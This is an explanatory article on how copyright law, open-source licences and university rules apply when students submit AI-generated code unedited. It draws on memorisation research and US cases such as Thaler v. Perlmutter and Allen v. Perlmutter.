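# Copyright, licences and academic rules for AI-written code that students reuse unedited

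## What copyright, licences and universities each ask about a piece of code

Tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot use large language models to write program code on request, and a student can hand in the result unchanged. Copyright law, software licences and university rules all affect this practice. Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their work. Through licences, authors share part of that control with other people, usually on conditions. Universities decide which work may earn credit. The people who wrote these rules mostly had human programmers in mind. The same code can comply with one set of rules and break another.

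A second-year student with a data structures assignment asks a model for a Python cache class, which stores a limited number of results for reuse and, when full, discards the one that has gone unused longest. The model returns 60 lines, which she pastes into her project unchanged and submits. This is unedited reuse, meaning the use of a model's code with no change beyond formatting or renaming. After the course ends, she posts the project publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the MIT licence, with her name in the copyright notice. The licence is a short text that lets anyone reuse the code if they keep that notice.

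Her afternoon's work raises several questions, and different people get to answer them:

- Who owns the 60 lines, if anyone does? By putting her name in the notice, she has claimed that she does.
- Do the lines copy somebody else's program?
- If they do, what did that programmer's licence ask for in return?
- What did she agree to when she signed up for the tool, and what does its provider promise her?
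- Did the course allow help from a model, and did she have to disclose it?
- What will the next recipient want to know? An employer or an open-source project may have rules of its own about code from a model.

### What copyright protects in a program

Copyright law treats a program as a kind of literary work. In the United States, section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects "original works of authorship" but excludes any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation. When Congress was preparing that text in 1976, some people feared that copyright in software would let a programmer control a method as well as the code that carries it out. The House committee answered that copyright protects the programmer's expression but not the processes in the program. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* page also excludes program logic, algorithms and layouts. The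 Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, offers judges a model jury instruction on the same distinction in *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*.

European law makes much the same distinction. *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) protects "the expression in any form of a computer program" but not the underlying ideas and principles, including logic, algorithms and programming languages so far as these consist of ideas. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, applied this rule in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), a dispute between two software companies decided under an earlier version of the directive. It held that a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files are not forms of expression, so copyright in the program does not cover them.

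A few lines of code make this more concrete. Here is a method that looks up an item in a cache and marks it as freshly used:

```python
def get(self, key):
    if key not in self.items:
        return None
    value = self.items.pop(key)
    self.items[key] = value
    return value
```

Python's dictionaries keep items in the order in which they went in, so taking an item out and putting it back moves it to the end of the queue. The stalest item then sits at the front, ready for removal. Another programmer, using a ready-made ordered dictionary as the store, could carry out the same plan like this:

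```python
def lookup(self, wanted):
    try:
        self.store.move_to_end(wanted)
    except KeyError:
        return None
    return self.store[wanted]
```

Both use the same algorithm, which moves the item just used to the back of the queue. Anyone may take that algorithm or write a cache that behaves identically from the outside. But copyright can protect a particular way of writing the algorithm down, including the selection and arrangement of the statements, the division into methods and the comments.

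Six lines leave very little room for such choices, and it would be hard to claim copyright in either snippet on its own. Sixty lines leave more, although a cache is a textbook exercise and much of its structure follows from its function. Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, says that source files usually mix protected and unprotected material because code is so functional. Only a line-by-line comparison could settle how much of the student's class is protected.

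The threshold for copyright protection is low. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, a work is original if a human author created it independently, without copying, and with a minimal degree of creativity. Names and short phrases don't meet that threshold, so copyright does not protect a name such as `move_to_end`. The EU directive requires "the author's own intellectual creation" and forbids any test of the program's quality or beauty, and the American committee report rules out requirements of novelty or ingenuity. Copyright originality is this minimum of human creative choice, and even a clumsy cache that solves an old problem in an old way can have it. The hard part of the ownership question is whether anyone made such choices when a student typed one request and a model wrote the code.

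Protection is also automatic and begins when the author fixes the work in some lasting form, which for a programmer means saving the file. It requires no notice or registration, though the owner of an American work must register it, or have the Copyright Office refuse registration, before suing. Under current US law, protection lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Because software is a young field, most of the human-written code on the public internet is likely to be in copyright, whether or not the files mention an owner.

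A copyright owner has exclusive rights, which are things only the owner may do or allow. In the United States these include reproducing the work, distributing copies to the public and preparing derivative works, which are works based on an earlier one, such as translations and adaptations. The EU directive gives the owner similar control over reproduction "in part or in whole", alteration and distribution. If the student's 60 lines did reproduce someone's protected code, pasting them would be reproduction and posting them would be distribution. Renaming the variables would not help, because the owner also controls alteration. There are exceptions, such as fair use in the United States, the best known, but they depend heavily on the facts.

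### What a licence adds, and what a missing licence means

Software under copyright alone is "illegal to share by default", according to *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a group that campaigns for software people may freely use and share. A licence changes that default because in it the copyright holder states what other people may do with the code and on what terms.

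Open-source licences let anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose, including commercial ones. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves such licences, checks each against a definition with ten criteria. For the student, the most important difference between these licences is what they require of someone who passes the code on.

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any reuse if the notices stay in place. A company can build MIT-licensed code into a product whose source it keeps secret. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also allows changes and commercial use, but anyone who distributes a derivative work must put all of it, including their own new code, under the same licence. Most copyleft duties begin with distribution, so a programmer who keeps her changes to herself does not have to release their source. The Affero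 GPL also requires an offer of the source code to people who only use the program over a network.

The scope of copyleft is less clear than the definition suggests. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) general guidance limits it to actual derivatives and excludes separate works that are only distributed with the copyleft code. But the OSI's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* says the strongest form of copyleft can set conditions on all the other code in the same executable program. A class pasted into a student project seems much closer to that case than to two separate programs distributed together.

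(The OSI dislikes the word "permissive" here. It regards every open-source licence as permissive, and thinks the contrast makes copyleft's conditions sound like restrictions. Researchers use the pair regardless. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, sort open-source licences into exactly these two groups.)

If public code has no licence, nobody but the owner may copy, distribute or modify it without risking a takedown demand or a lawsuit, as GitHub's *No License* page explains. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* also says that the owner keeps all rights by default. By publishing in a public repository, the owner does accept GitHub's terms of service, which let other users view the code and "fork" it, that is, make their own copy of the repository on the site. Those terms do not let them use the code in their own projects. Making code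 publicly visible also does not put it in the public domain, which is the body of works that have no copyright because it expired or never existed.

A licence also depends on copyright. The FSFE points out that if nobody owns the 60 lines, nobody can attach conditions to them. The student's MIT licence would then have no effect on that part of the project. If somebody else owns the lines, she has granted permissions she had no right to grant.

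### How a model produces the code

On its own, a language model writes a cache class token by token rather than looking it up in a store of files. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. *RepoMark* (2025) describes a loop in which the model uses the tokens so far to score every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A selection rule picks one, often with some randomness among the likeliest candidates, and the system appends it to the text. The loop repeats until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The scores come from training. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), a new network starts with random weights, and developers repeatedly expose it to examples, making small adjustments that improve its performance. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) explains that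 a model trained on code picks up syntax, structure and common coding patterns, and that further training on pairs of instructions and answers teaches it to respond to a request like the student's. (Some newer systems, including *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), use a different method called diffusion, but token-by-token writing is still the dominant approach.) Developers want the model to learn patterns that carry over to new problems, but it can also memorise passages of its training data. The basic loop does not track which programs a pattern came from or what licences they had, so the 60 lines reach the student without provenance, the record of a piece of code's source and licence.

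### Two meanings of "original"

Programmers noticed the licensing problem early. Al-Kaswan and Izadi trace it to social media posts in which developers showed Copilot producing copyrighted code word for word, without the credit or the licence terms, and in one case with the wrong author's name. Computing educators had raised the worry in print by December 2022. In *Programming Is Hard*, Becker, Denny and colleagues (2022) asked what such tools would do to introductory programming courses. The paper was published in the proceedings of the March 2023 SIGCSE computing education conference.

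Becker and colleagues wrote more about cheating than about licensing. OpenAI's Codex, the model then behind Copilot, had already outperformed almost 80% of the students in one introductory course on exam questions. Its solutions also varied from one request to the next, so two students who relied on it would not necessarily hand in matching files. In a single short paragraph on licensing, Becker and colleagues warned that a developer who receives code through a model may have licence duties without knowing it, and they thought educators were responsible for telling students this.

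It makes sense to discuss misconduct, attribution and licensing separately, because "original" means different things in a copyright dispute and in a course handbook. For copyright, a work is original if a human made at least a few creative choices in it. Academic originality is a requirement on the student. The work she submits for credit must be her own, or the course must permit all the help she had and she must disclose it. A student who understands a standard sorting routine and types it out from memory can meet the academic requirement even if the code is too ordinary for copyright to protect. If a friend lets her copy his homework, his permission resolves the copyright issue, but submitting the copy as her own is still misconduct.

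The academic requirement is also unclear in places. Becker and colleagues noted that code editors had long completed lines automatically, and that Copilot's suggestions could look the same. They argued that it would be unjust to punish beginners who cannot tell the two apart for using the wrong one. This is a fair point about a half-finished line, but a much weaker defence for a student who asked for a whole class and pasted it in.

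Suppose her course bans language models altogether, and the 60 lines resemble no existing program beyond what all caches have in common. She has infringed nobody's copyright, and no licence applies to the code she took. She has still committed misconduct, because she presented the code as her own work when the rules required her to write it herself.

In a variation of this case, the course allows models if students disclose them, and she states in her report that a model wrote the cache class. This satisfies her lecturer. But 50 of the 60 lines, including comments, match a cache in a GPL-licensed library, and they contain enough creative choice for copyright to protect them. When she posts the project under the MIT licence, she tells others that they may use this code in a closed product, which the library's author never allowed. She has also left out the author's notice. Her disclosure fixes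 neither problem, because it only credits the model, while the GPL requires her to keep the author's notice and release the code under the GPL's own terms. If the library had been under the MIT licence, her choice of licence would have been fine, but leaving out the notice would still have been a breach.

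## How a model comes to repeat existing code

In the case of the GPL-licensed library, 50 of the student's 60 lines matched somebody else's file, although the model has no store of files to copy from. The cause would be memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data exactly or almost exactly. Training raises the scores of the tokens that came next in each example. From most passages the model learns only general patterns, but for a few, the original next token scores so far above the alternatives that the model reproduces the passage through its usual token-by-token generation.

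The most famous case is from 2021, when the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to produce the full "fast inverse square root" routine from the video game Quake, including its comments (Hanmongkolchai, 2025, *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*). The game's source code is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, which Copilot did not mention. In an internal trial that year, GitHub found that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions repeated existing code verbatim. Both findings are dated, since the models behind Copilot have changed many times.

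### From repeated files to a repeated answer

Memorisation usually starts with repetition in the training data, and public code contains a lot of it. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 70% of the files on GitHub are clones of other files. File histories add more repetition, because newer training sets often include every past version of a file, and each version usually differs from the one before by only a few lines. In a random sample of 306 public repositories, Chopra found that the history of a typical one held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Developers remove duplicates before training, but a filter for exact copies caught none of these because no two versions were identical. A filter for near-copies reduced the 19 copies to about two.

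Each copy of a passage in the training data gives training another chance to push the same scores in the same direction. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models seldom memorise passages that occur rarely, and memorisation grows faster than the number of copies. Models trained on data with duplicates produced about ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on a version with the duplicates removed. *Merlin* (2026) cites research that estimated the effect of near-copies at roughly 0.8 times that of exact copies. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary prose, though, and according to the survey it is uncertain whether duplication works the same way for code.

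Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied code directly in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. Python functions that their model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data they searched, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce in any form. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the findings on prose.

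The prompt also affects whether a model repeats existing code. A model's scores depend on the tokens that came before, so a memorised passage tends to surface when the preceding text resembles what came before it in the original. A prompt containing the opening comments, imports and half the methods of a particular library is therefore more likely to reproduce the rest of that library than a request for "a cache class", which loosely fits thousands of files.

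Whether a model repeats existing code also depends on decoding, the rule for picking each token from the model's scores. Suppose a memorised function is 100 tokens long and the model gives the original's next token a probability of 0.99 at every step. If the system draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it reproduces the whole function 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 0.9 per token, the chance drops to about 1 in 38,000. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, reproduces the function every time as long as the original's token ranks first at every step, even if its probability is only 0.4. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero amounts to greedy decoding, and raising it gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

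*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives estimates of 0.1% to 10% for the share of training sequences that models memorise, depending on the model, the data and the procedure. These figures don't measure how often answers contain memorised code, and a student who asks ordinary questions may never receive any.

### Exact, renamed and near-miss clones

Researchers who compare generated code with existing code need to say what they count as a match. A code clone is a piece of code that matches another exactly, or after renaming or small edits. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use the standard classification. Take this as the original:

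```python
def average(marks):
    total = sum(marks)
    return total / len(marks)
```

An exact clone may differ only in spacing, layout and comments:

```python
def average(marks):
    total = sum(marks)  # add up all marks
    return total / len(marks)
```

A renamed clone keeps the structure but changes names, types or fixed values:

```python
def mean(scores):
    s = sum(scores)
    return s / len(scores)
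```

In a near-miss clone, someone has also added, removed or changed a statement:

```python
def mean(scores):
    s = sum(scores)
    return round(s / len(scores), 1)
```

There are also semantic clones, which do the same job with different code, like the `get` and `lookup` methods of the two caches shown earlier. If a student pastes in an exact clone and changes the variable names, the result is a renamed clone, but it still counts as unedited reuse, which allows changes to formatting and names.

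Finding a clone does not prove memorisation. Thousands of people have written the three-line average above without copying anyone, and a model could also produce it from general patterns. Gurioli and colleagues use their system to look for candidate sources, and they make no claim about how the model came to produce the code. They restrict the system to exact and renamed clones because output that matches more loosely may be a blend of many files, with no single source.

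### A test for "striking similarity"

In court, one way to show that a human author copied a work is to point to a similarity so striking that it rules out independent creation. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2025, turned this idea into a test for code.

They needed a model whose training data they could inspect, and chose WizardCoder, which has 15 billion parameters. They drew 10,000 Python functions from its training data and another 10,000 that it had very probably never encountered. For each function, the prompt contained the file's opening comments, its imports, the function's name and inputs, and the written description of what it does. The model had to supply the body. Textual similarity alone could not separate the two groups, because some simple functions came out identical even though the model had never seen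 them. Xu and colleagues therefore settled on four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The original function's body is longer than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly a count of the separate paths through the code, is above 3.
- The generated text scores above 0.6 out of 1 on at least one of three similarity measures.
- At least one comment is identical.

Of the 20,000 outputs, 24 met the standard, and all 24 came from the training data. In a second round, with new functions and two models, 33 outputs met it, again all from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then compared those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, the reviewers thought independent creation could be ruled out in 32 of them.

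The test is strict enough to miss some likely copies. In one of the paper's examples, a 27-line function had a similarity score of 0.88 but failed because it had too few branches and no matching comments. The test therefore cannot detect a copy that has no comments. The comment condition still makes sense, because programmers have far more freedom in wording a comment than in writing a loop.

Xu and colleagues then ran 14 models on 4,187 Python functions taken from widely copied files with a clear licence notice. The median file appeared in 54 projects. The team used greedy decoding, and whenever an output met the standard, they asked the model for the licence.

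| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | no cases |
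| GLM-4-9B | 0 | no cases | no cases |

The copyleft column is based on very few cases, so it is weak evidence about any single model. Of the 435 strikingly similar outputs that the 14 models produced in total, only 25 matched copyleft code, and the models named the right licence for two of those. Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark but less than 6% of the matches, perhaps because some developers had kept copyleft code out of their training data.

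Every prompt came from a popular file and included the context around the original code, which is close to ideal for drawing out memorised code, so these rates don't represent everyday requests. A student who describes a cache in her own words should see fewer matches by this standard. Rates rise with a looser standard or a larger collection to compare against. Benito Bethencourt's undated conference talk, *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance*, describes follow-up research that used a reference set 35 times larger and found "significantly higher" similarity rates. The abstract gives no figures for those rates, and a larger reference set will also produce more coincidental matches.

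### Unreliable licence labels in the training data

Some developers try to train only on permissively licensed code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the developers of The Stack, a large public dataset, kept 6.4 terabytes out of more than 102. The automatic licence detectors behind such filters wrongly reject some permissive code and let some restricted code through. The survey also describes how to handle identical code that appears under different licences as an open problem.

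Xu and colleagues found copyleft files in the data used for the StarCoder models, even though its developers had excluded copyleft repositories. Often a file's licence differed from its repository's. Such problems seem to be common, as *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites Katzy and colleagues as finding licence inconsistencies in every training dataset they examined. *CodeIPPrompt*, a 2023 test of code models, also traced matches with restricted code to the training data. Developers had included some of that code on purpose and the rest because of inconsistent labels.

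People also repost code under the wrong licence, which is sometimes called licence laundering. Hanmongkolchai mentions this as a source of contamination. The student in the earlier example does it by accident when she publishes 50 GPL lines under the MIT licence. A later training run could include her copy as permissively licensed code.

Checking each file's licence should help. Xu and colleagues credit such a check for StarCoder2 producing no strikingly similar copyleft code. This is weak evidence because the model had only 13 matches in total. At the overall copyleft share of 6%, fewer than one of them would be expected to be copyleft anyway.

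### ChatGPT inside copyleft classes

Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, tested how much the surrounding code matters. They took 7,347 Java methods, each with at least ten non-empty lines, from 146 popular repositories with copyleft licences and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write each method five times. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that breaks programs into tokens and measures how many match, so superficial edits make little difference. After inspecting samples by hand, they treated scores above 0.7 as suspicious.

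In the basic version, the prompt contained only the method's signature and description. The average score over the five answers was above 0.7 for 1.48% of methods, and the closest answer scored above 0.7 for 3.35%. Most methods (83%) scored zero.

Adding the rest of the original class to the prompt raised these figures to 9.73% and 19.50%. In a follow-up on 631 methods that had already looked suspicious with the full class, Colombo and colleagues added only the class's boilerplate getters and setters, short methods that read or change a stored value. This raised the share with an average above 0.7 from 4.12% to 9.66%.

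The full-class version is a worst case, because everything around the gap was already a copy of copyleft code. A student who wrote her own class is not in that position, but one who extends a GPL-licensed project, or whose lecturer took the starter code from one, is much closer to it. A student can also reach that position gradually, because each matching answer she accepts makes her file a little more like the original, which makes the next match more likely.

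Colombo and colleagues tried two ways to reduce matches, with little effect. Telling the model not to copy any known implementation made no significant difference, even though they tested this on the methods with the closest matches. Changing the temperature had mixed results. At 0, the share of methods with a suspicious average was slightly higher than at the default of 1 (1.89% against 1.48%), but the share with at least one suspicious answer was lower (2.05% against 3.35%). This is probably because five answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical. The maximum setting of 2 reduced matches somewhat but risked worse code.

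### Newer models and coding agents

The models in these two experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Meeus and colleagues, at Meta and Imperial College London, provide more recent figures for open models and use a stricter definition of memorisation. They compared versions of a model from before and after it trained on a particular batch of code. They counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not, because a capable model will write some boilerplate correctly even if it has never seen the file. On one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% almost verbatim and the earlier version reproduced 1.2%, but only 0.5% met the stricter definition. Across four models and five programming languages, the share that met it ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%, and a smaller version of OLMo-3 memorised less than the large one.

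Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that reappeared in different words. They ran the original and generated code on the same inputs and compared the results. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions reappeared with the same behaviour but different enough wording that an ordinary text comparison would miss them. Copyright does not cover a program's functionality, so this kind of repetition probably matters more to a company with secret business rules than to a student with a licence problem.

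There is good evidence from 2026 that commercial models memorise code, but it does not measure how often their ordinary answers repeat it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models over up to 15 turns, to see whether they had memorised the fixes. GPT-5.2 produced one original fix exactly from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the task's ID alone. These were deliberate attempts to extract code from well-known projects, which is very different from a homework request.

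Exposure to code in training does not always visibly affect a model's results, either. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 collections of programming tasks, including two bug collections that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. The models gained surprisingly little from any familiarity with those two collections.

The code already in a project probably matters more when a student uses a coding agent, which reads and edits whole projects. The agent gives the model a lot of existing code before it writes anything, and in the experiment with Java classes, doing this increased matches most. If the project is the student's own work, the extra code should make the output more like her project and less like other people's code. In a modified copy of an open-source program, it would make the output more like the original.

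### What Min-K% can tell a lecturer

All of these measurements compare an output with a known original, which a lecturer marking assignments rarely has. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (Maity, Belbachir and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without the original by estimating how familiar a piece of code is to a model.

The Min-K% method feeds the code to the model and records the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. It takes the logarithm of each probability and averages the lowest ones. The idea is that new code nearly always contains a few tokens to which the model gives a low probability, such as an odd variable name, while code from the training data contains fewer. Suppose the two least likely tokens in one snippet have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so the average of their logarithms is about −0.8. In another snippet they are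 0.05 and 0.02, and the average is about −3.5. The first snippet is more likely to come from the training data. The method classifies a snippet as training data if its score is above a threshold set between the typical scores of new code and training code.

Maity and colleagues tried this on Python answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, which they assumed the models had trained on. They compared these with altered versions they had generated, some with broken logic and some in other programming languages. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training sample scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The commercial models ranged from 0.535 to 0.654, with GPT-5 at 0.566, while DistilGPT-2, an old and small model, reached 0.713. These results are poor, because the altered versions differed so drastically from the originals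 that the comparison should have been easy.

The researchers then applied the method to notebooks from five student groups at a hackathon, who had shared their chat logs to show which parts came from a model. The AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 in 100 student-written segments, the method caught fewer than 9 in 100 of the generated ones, which is too unreliable for a lecturer to base an accusation on.

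A more basic problem, which Maity and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that Min-K% looks for code that was in the training data. A student could have copied such code from Stack Overflow without using a model, or written it herself if it is a standard solution. The groups were predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, an exercise that appears in many tutorials, so even honest work would contain many familiar lines. New code from a model can also score high, because models generate likely tokens.

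### From one answer to a whole class

A low rate per answer can still add up. Suppose each answer has the same probability *p* of matching existing code, and the answers are independent, so that a match in one says nothing about the others. The chance that none of *n* answers matches is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses GitHub's old figure of 0.1% and two values from the range that Xu and colleagues found. None of these rates was measured on homework.

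| Rate per answer | 30 answers | 200 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 45% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If 1% of a model's answers match existing code, a student who pastes in one answer has a 1% chance of submitting a match. In a class of 200 where every student does this, the expected number of matches is two, and at least one is very likely.

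Matches within a class are unlikely to be independent, because students work on the same assignment and many will send similar prompts to the same tool. Matches clustered in the data from Colombo and colleagues. With the basic prompt, 61 methods had at least one answer with a perfect similarity score, and for 11 of them all five answers had one. Five out of five would almost never happen if every answer had the same small, independent chance of a perfect match, so some methods are much easier to reproduce than others.

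If all 200 students send an identical prompt to a tool with no randomness, they all receive the same answer, so the chance of any match is 1% instead of 87%. But if that answer does match, all 200 students have the same copied code, so the expected number of matches is still two. Real classes fall somewhere between identical and independent answers, since prompts vary and most chat tools add some randomness.

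### Why homework is a special case

Standard exercises meet most of the conditions for a match. Students and teachers have posted near-identical solutions for years, so the training data probably contains many copies. The assignment text is often public too, and a student who pastes it into a prompt gives the model the same words that precede those solutions online.

The main example of a match that Colombo and colleagues give is a well-known exercise from coding-practice sites. The method `minimumBribes` counts how many people in a queue have paid to move forward, and prints "Too chaotic" if anyone has moved too far. GPT-4 Turbo's version got a perfect similarity score against the one in a copyleft repository, but the exercise itself specifies the method's name and the printed message. Many solutions are public, and the match does not show which of them the model learned from, or whether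 the repository's owner was the first to write the code.

Matches of this kind are more likely than the general rates suggest, but they often involve little that copyright protects. When the task fixes the names, the output and the sensible algorithm, few creative choices remain. The cache's `get` method could never meet the striking-similarity standard, even as an exact copy, because it is too short and has too few branches. But if the full 60-line class shared comments, unusual helper methods or a harmless mistake with somebody's existing code, the exercise being common would no longer explain the resemblance.

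An unusual assignment, such as a simulator for the local bus network, has few public solutions, so the model's code is less likely to match one. If it does, the matching code is much easier to trace to a particular author and more likely to contain enough of that author's own choices for a court to take an infringement claim seriously.

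## Who owns code that a model wrote

If the student's 60 lines match nobody's code, probably nobody owns them in the United States, although the copyright notice on her project implies that she does. No earlier programmer has a claim to them, and the company behind the model is unlikely to make one, because many providers' terms pass on to the user whatever rights the provider has in the output. British law may treat the lines differently, and Chinese courts have accepted some users of image generators as authors.

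### What the US Copyright Office counts as human authorship

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the fullest official account of the American position. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, about half of which dealt with the protection of AI output. The vast majority of those commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI has no copyright, but they disagreed about output to which a person had contributed.

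The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that existing law could handle AI-generated work. Copyright covers AI output only where a human had enough control over its "expressive elements", and prompts alone don't give a user that control, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. Chauvet (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office*, quotes the Office's reasoning that prompts convey ideas and the user "lacks control over the conversion of their ideas into fixed expression". The student's request described only what the program should do, which copyright never protects. The division into methods, the order of the statements and the wording of the comments all came from the model.

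A person can still own part of what comes out. If she gives the model something she wrote, and her work remains perceptible in the output, she keeps her copyright in that part. Say the student had already written this much of the cache:

```python
# Oldest result leaves first, like milk in a fridge.
def put(self, key, value):
    self.shelf.pop(key, None)
    self.shelf[key] = value
```

She asks the model to add a size limit and gets this back:

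```python
# Oldest result leaves first, like milk in a fridge.
def put(self, key, value):
    self.shelf.pop(key, None)
    self.shelf[key] = value
    if len(self.shelf) > self.limit:
        oldest = next(iter(self.shelf))
        del self.shelf[oldest]
```

She still owns the comment and the first three lines of code, to the extent that copyright protects anything this short. The model wrote the last three lines.

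She can also own creative changes she makes to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated material, for example when she combines it with her own writing. Chauvet gives the example of a film with AI-generated special effects, which has copyright even if the effects on their own do not. The Office decides case by case and has set no percentage or minimum number of edits.

### What the courts decided in Thaler, and what they left open

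The best-known American case on AI authorship is about a picture. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

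The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. The Act gives copyright to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to hold property. The length of protection depends on the author's lifetime, heirs can inherit certain rights, and a transfer requires the owner's signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The judges concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human, though they did not make any one of these attributes a condition of authorship. For example, a person without children can still be an author.

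Thaler also argued that he owned the picture in the way an employer owns what its staff produce. The trial court rejected this because the rule for employers applies only when a copyright exists, and this picture never had one. The same problem affects any provider that promises to transfer its rights in generated code, because it can transfer only rights that exist.

The appeals court left several matters undecided:

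- It did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, because the Act was enough to settle the case.
- It did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously, and he raised this argument too late.
- It did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for practising lawyers, quotes the court's remark that such disagreements were "neither here nor there", since Thaler had named only a machine.

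On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, without comment. In *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, Bomboy (2026) writes that the justices agreed with the government and the appeals court by doing so. That goes too far, because a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. The government's lawyer had told the justices that the case raised no broader question about registering works created using AI. Bomboy also quotes the appeals court's explanation that the author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". This leaves room for a student to be the author of code she made with a model, without specifying what she would have to do to qualify.

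### 624 prompts for one picture

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal trial court in Colorado, concerns the issue that Thaler raised too late. In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time the system produced four images, and Allen could ask for variations on one of them. After choosing an image, he retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He applied to register the whole picture as his own. The Copyright Office offered to register his own contributions if he excluded the generated image from the claim. Allen declined, the Office refused registration, and he sued.

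IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises Allen's case. The Supreme Court has called the required level of creativity "extremely low". In 1884 it accepted the photographer Napoleon Sarony as the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image. Allen contends that he too made the creative decisions and used a machine to carry them out. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he added that copyright has long protected lucky accidents, and that courts have never denied photographers protection for having too little control over a specific result. He also accuses the Copyright Office of inventing its test, since the Copyright Act does not restrict the tools an author may use.

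In its January 2026 *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that using a machine does not rule out authorship. But Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies and arranged the light, so the parts of the photograph that mattered came from his decisions. Allen had given Midjourney a subject, a tone, a style and similar instructions, and Midjourney had turned them into particular figures and colours. The Office compared him to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

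The US Copyright Office pointed out that results vary widely, citing one prompt in the record, "celadon owl pitcher", that produced twelve quite different pitchers. It argued that if the same words lead to twelve different designs, the person who typed them cannot have chosen the design, though it did not claim that randomness rules out copyright. American copyright does not reward effort, and the Office took Allen's 624 attempts as evidence that he could not direct the system and had to keep trying until he liked something.

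The evidence about Midjourney in 2022 favours the Office's side of the camera analogy. But the court could decide the case without settling much for anyone else. If more than a trivial part of the picture came from Midjourney, the judge could uphold the refusal just because Allen would not exclude that part from the claim. The Office also argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back to be reconsidered.

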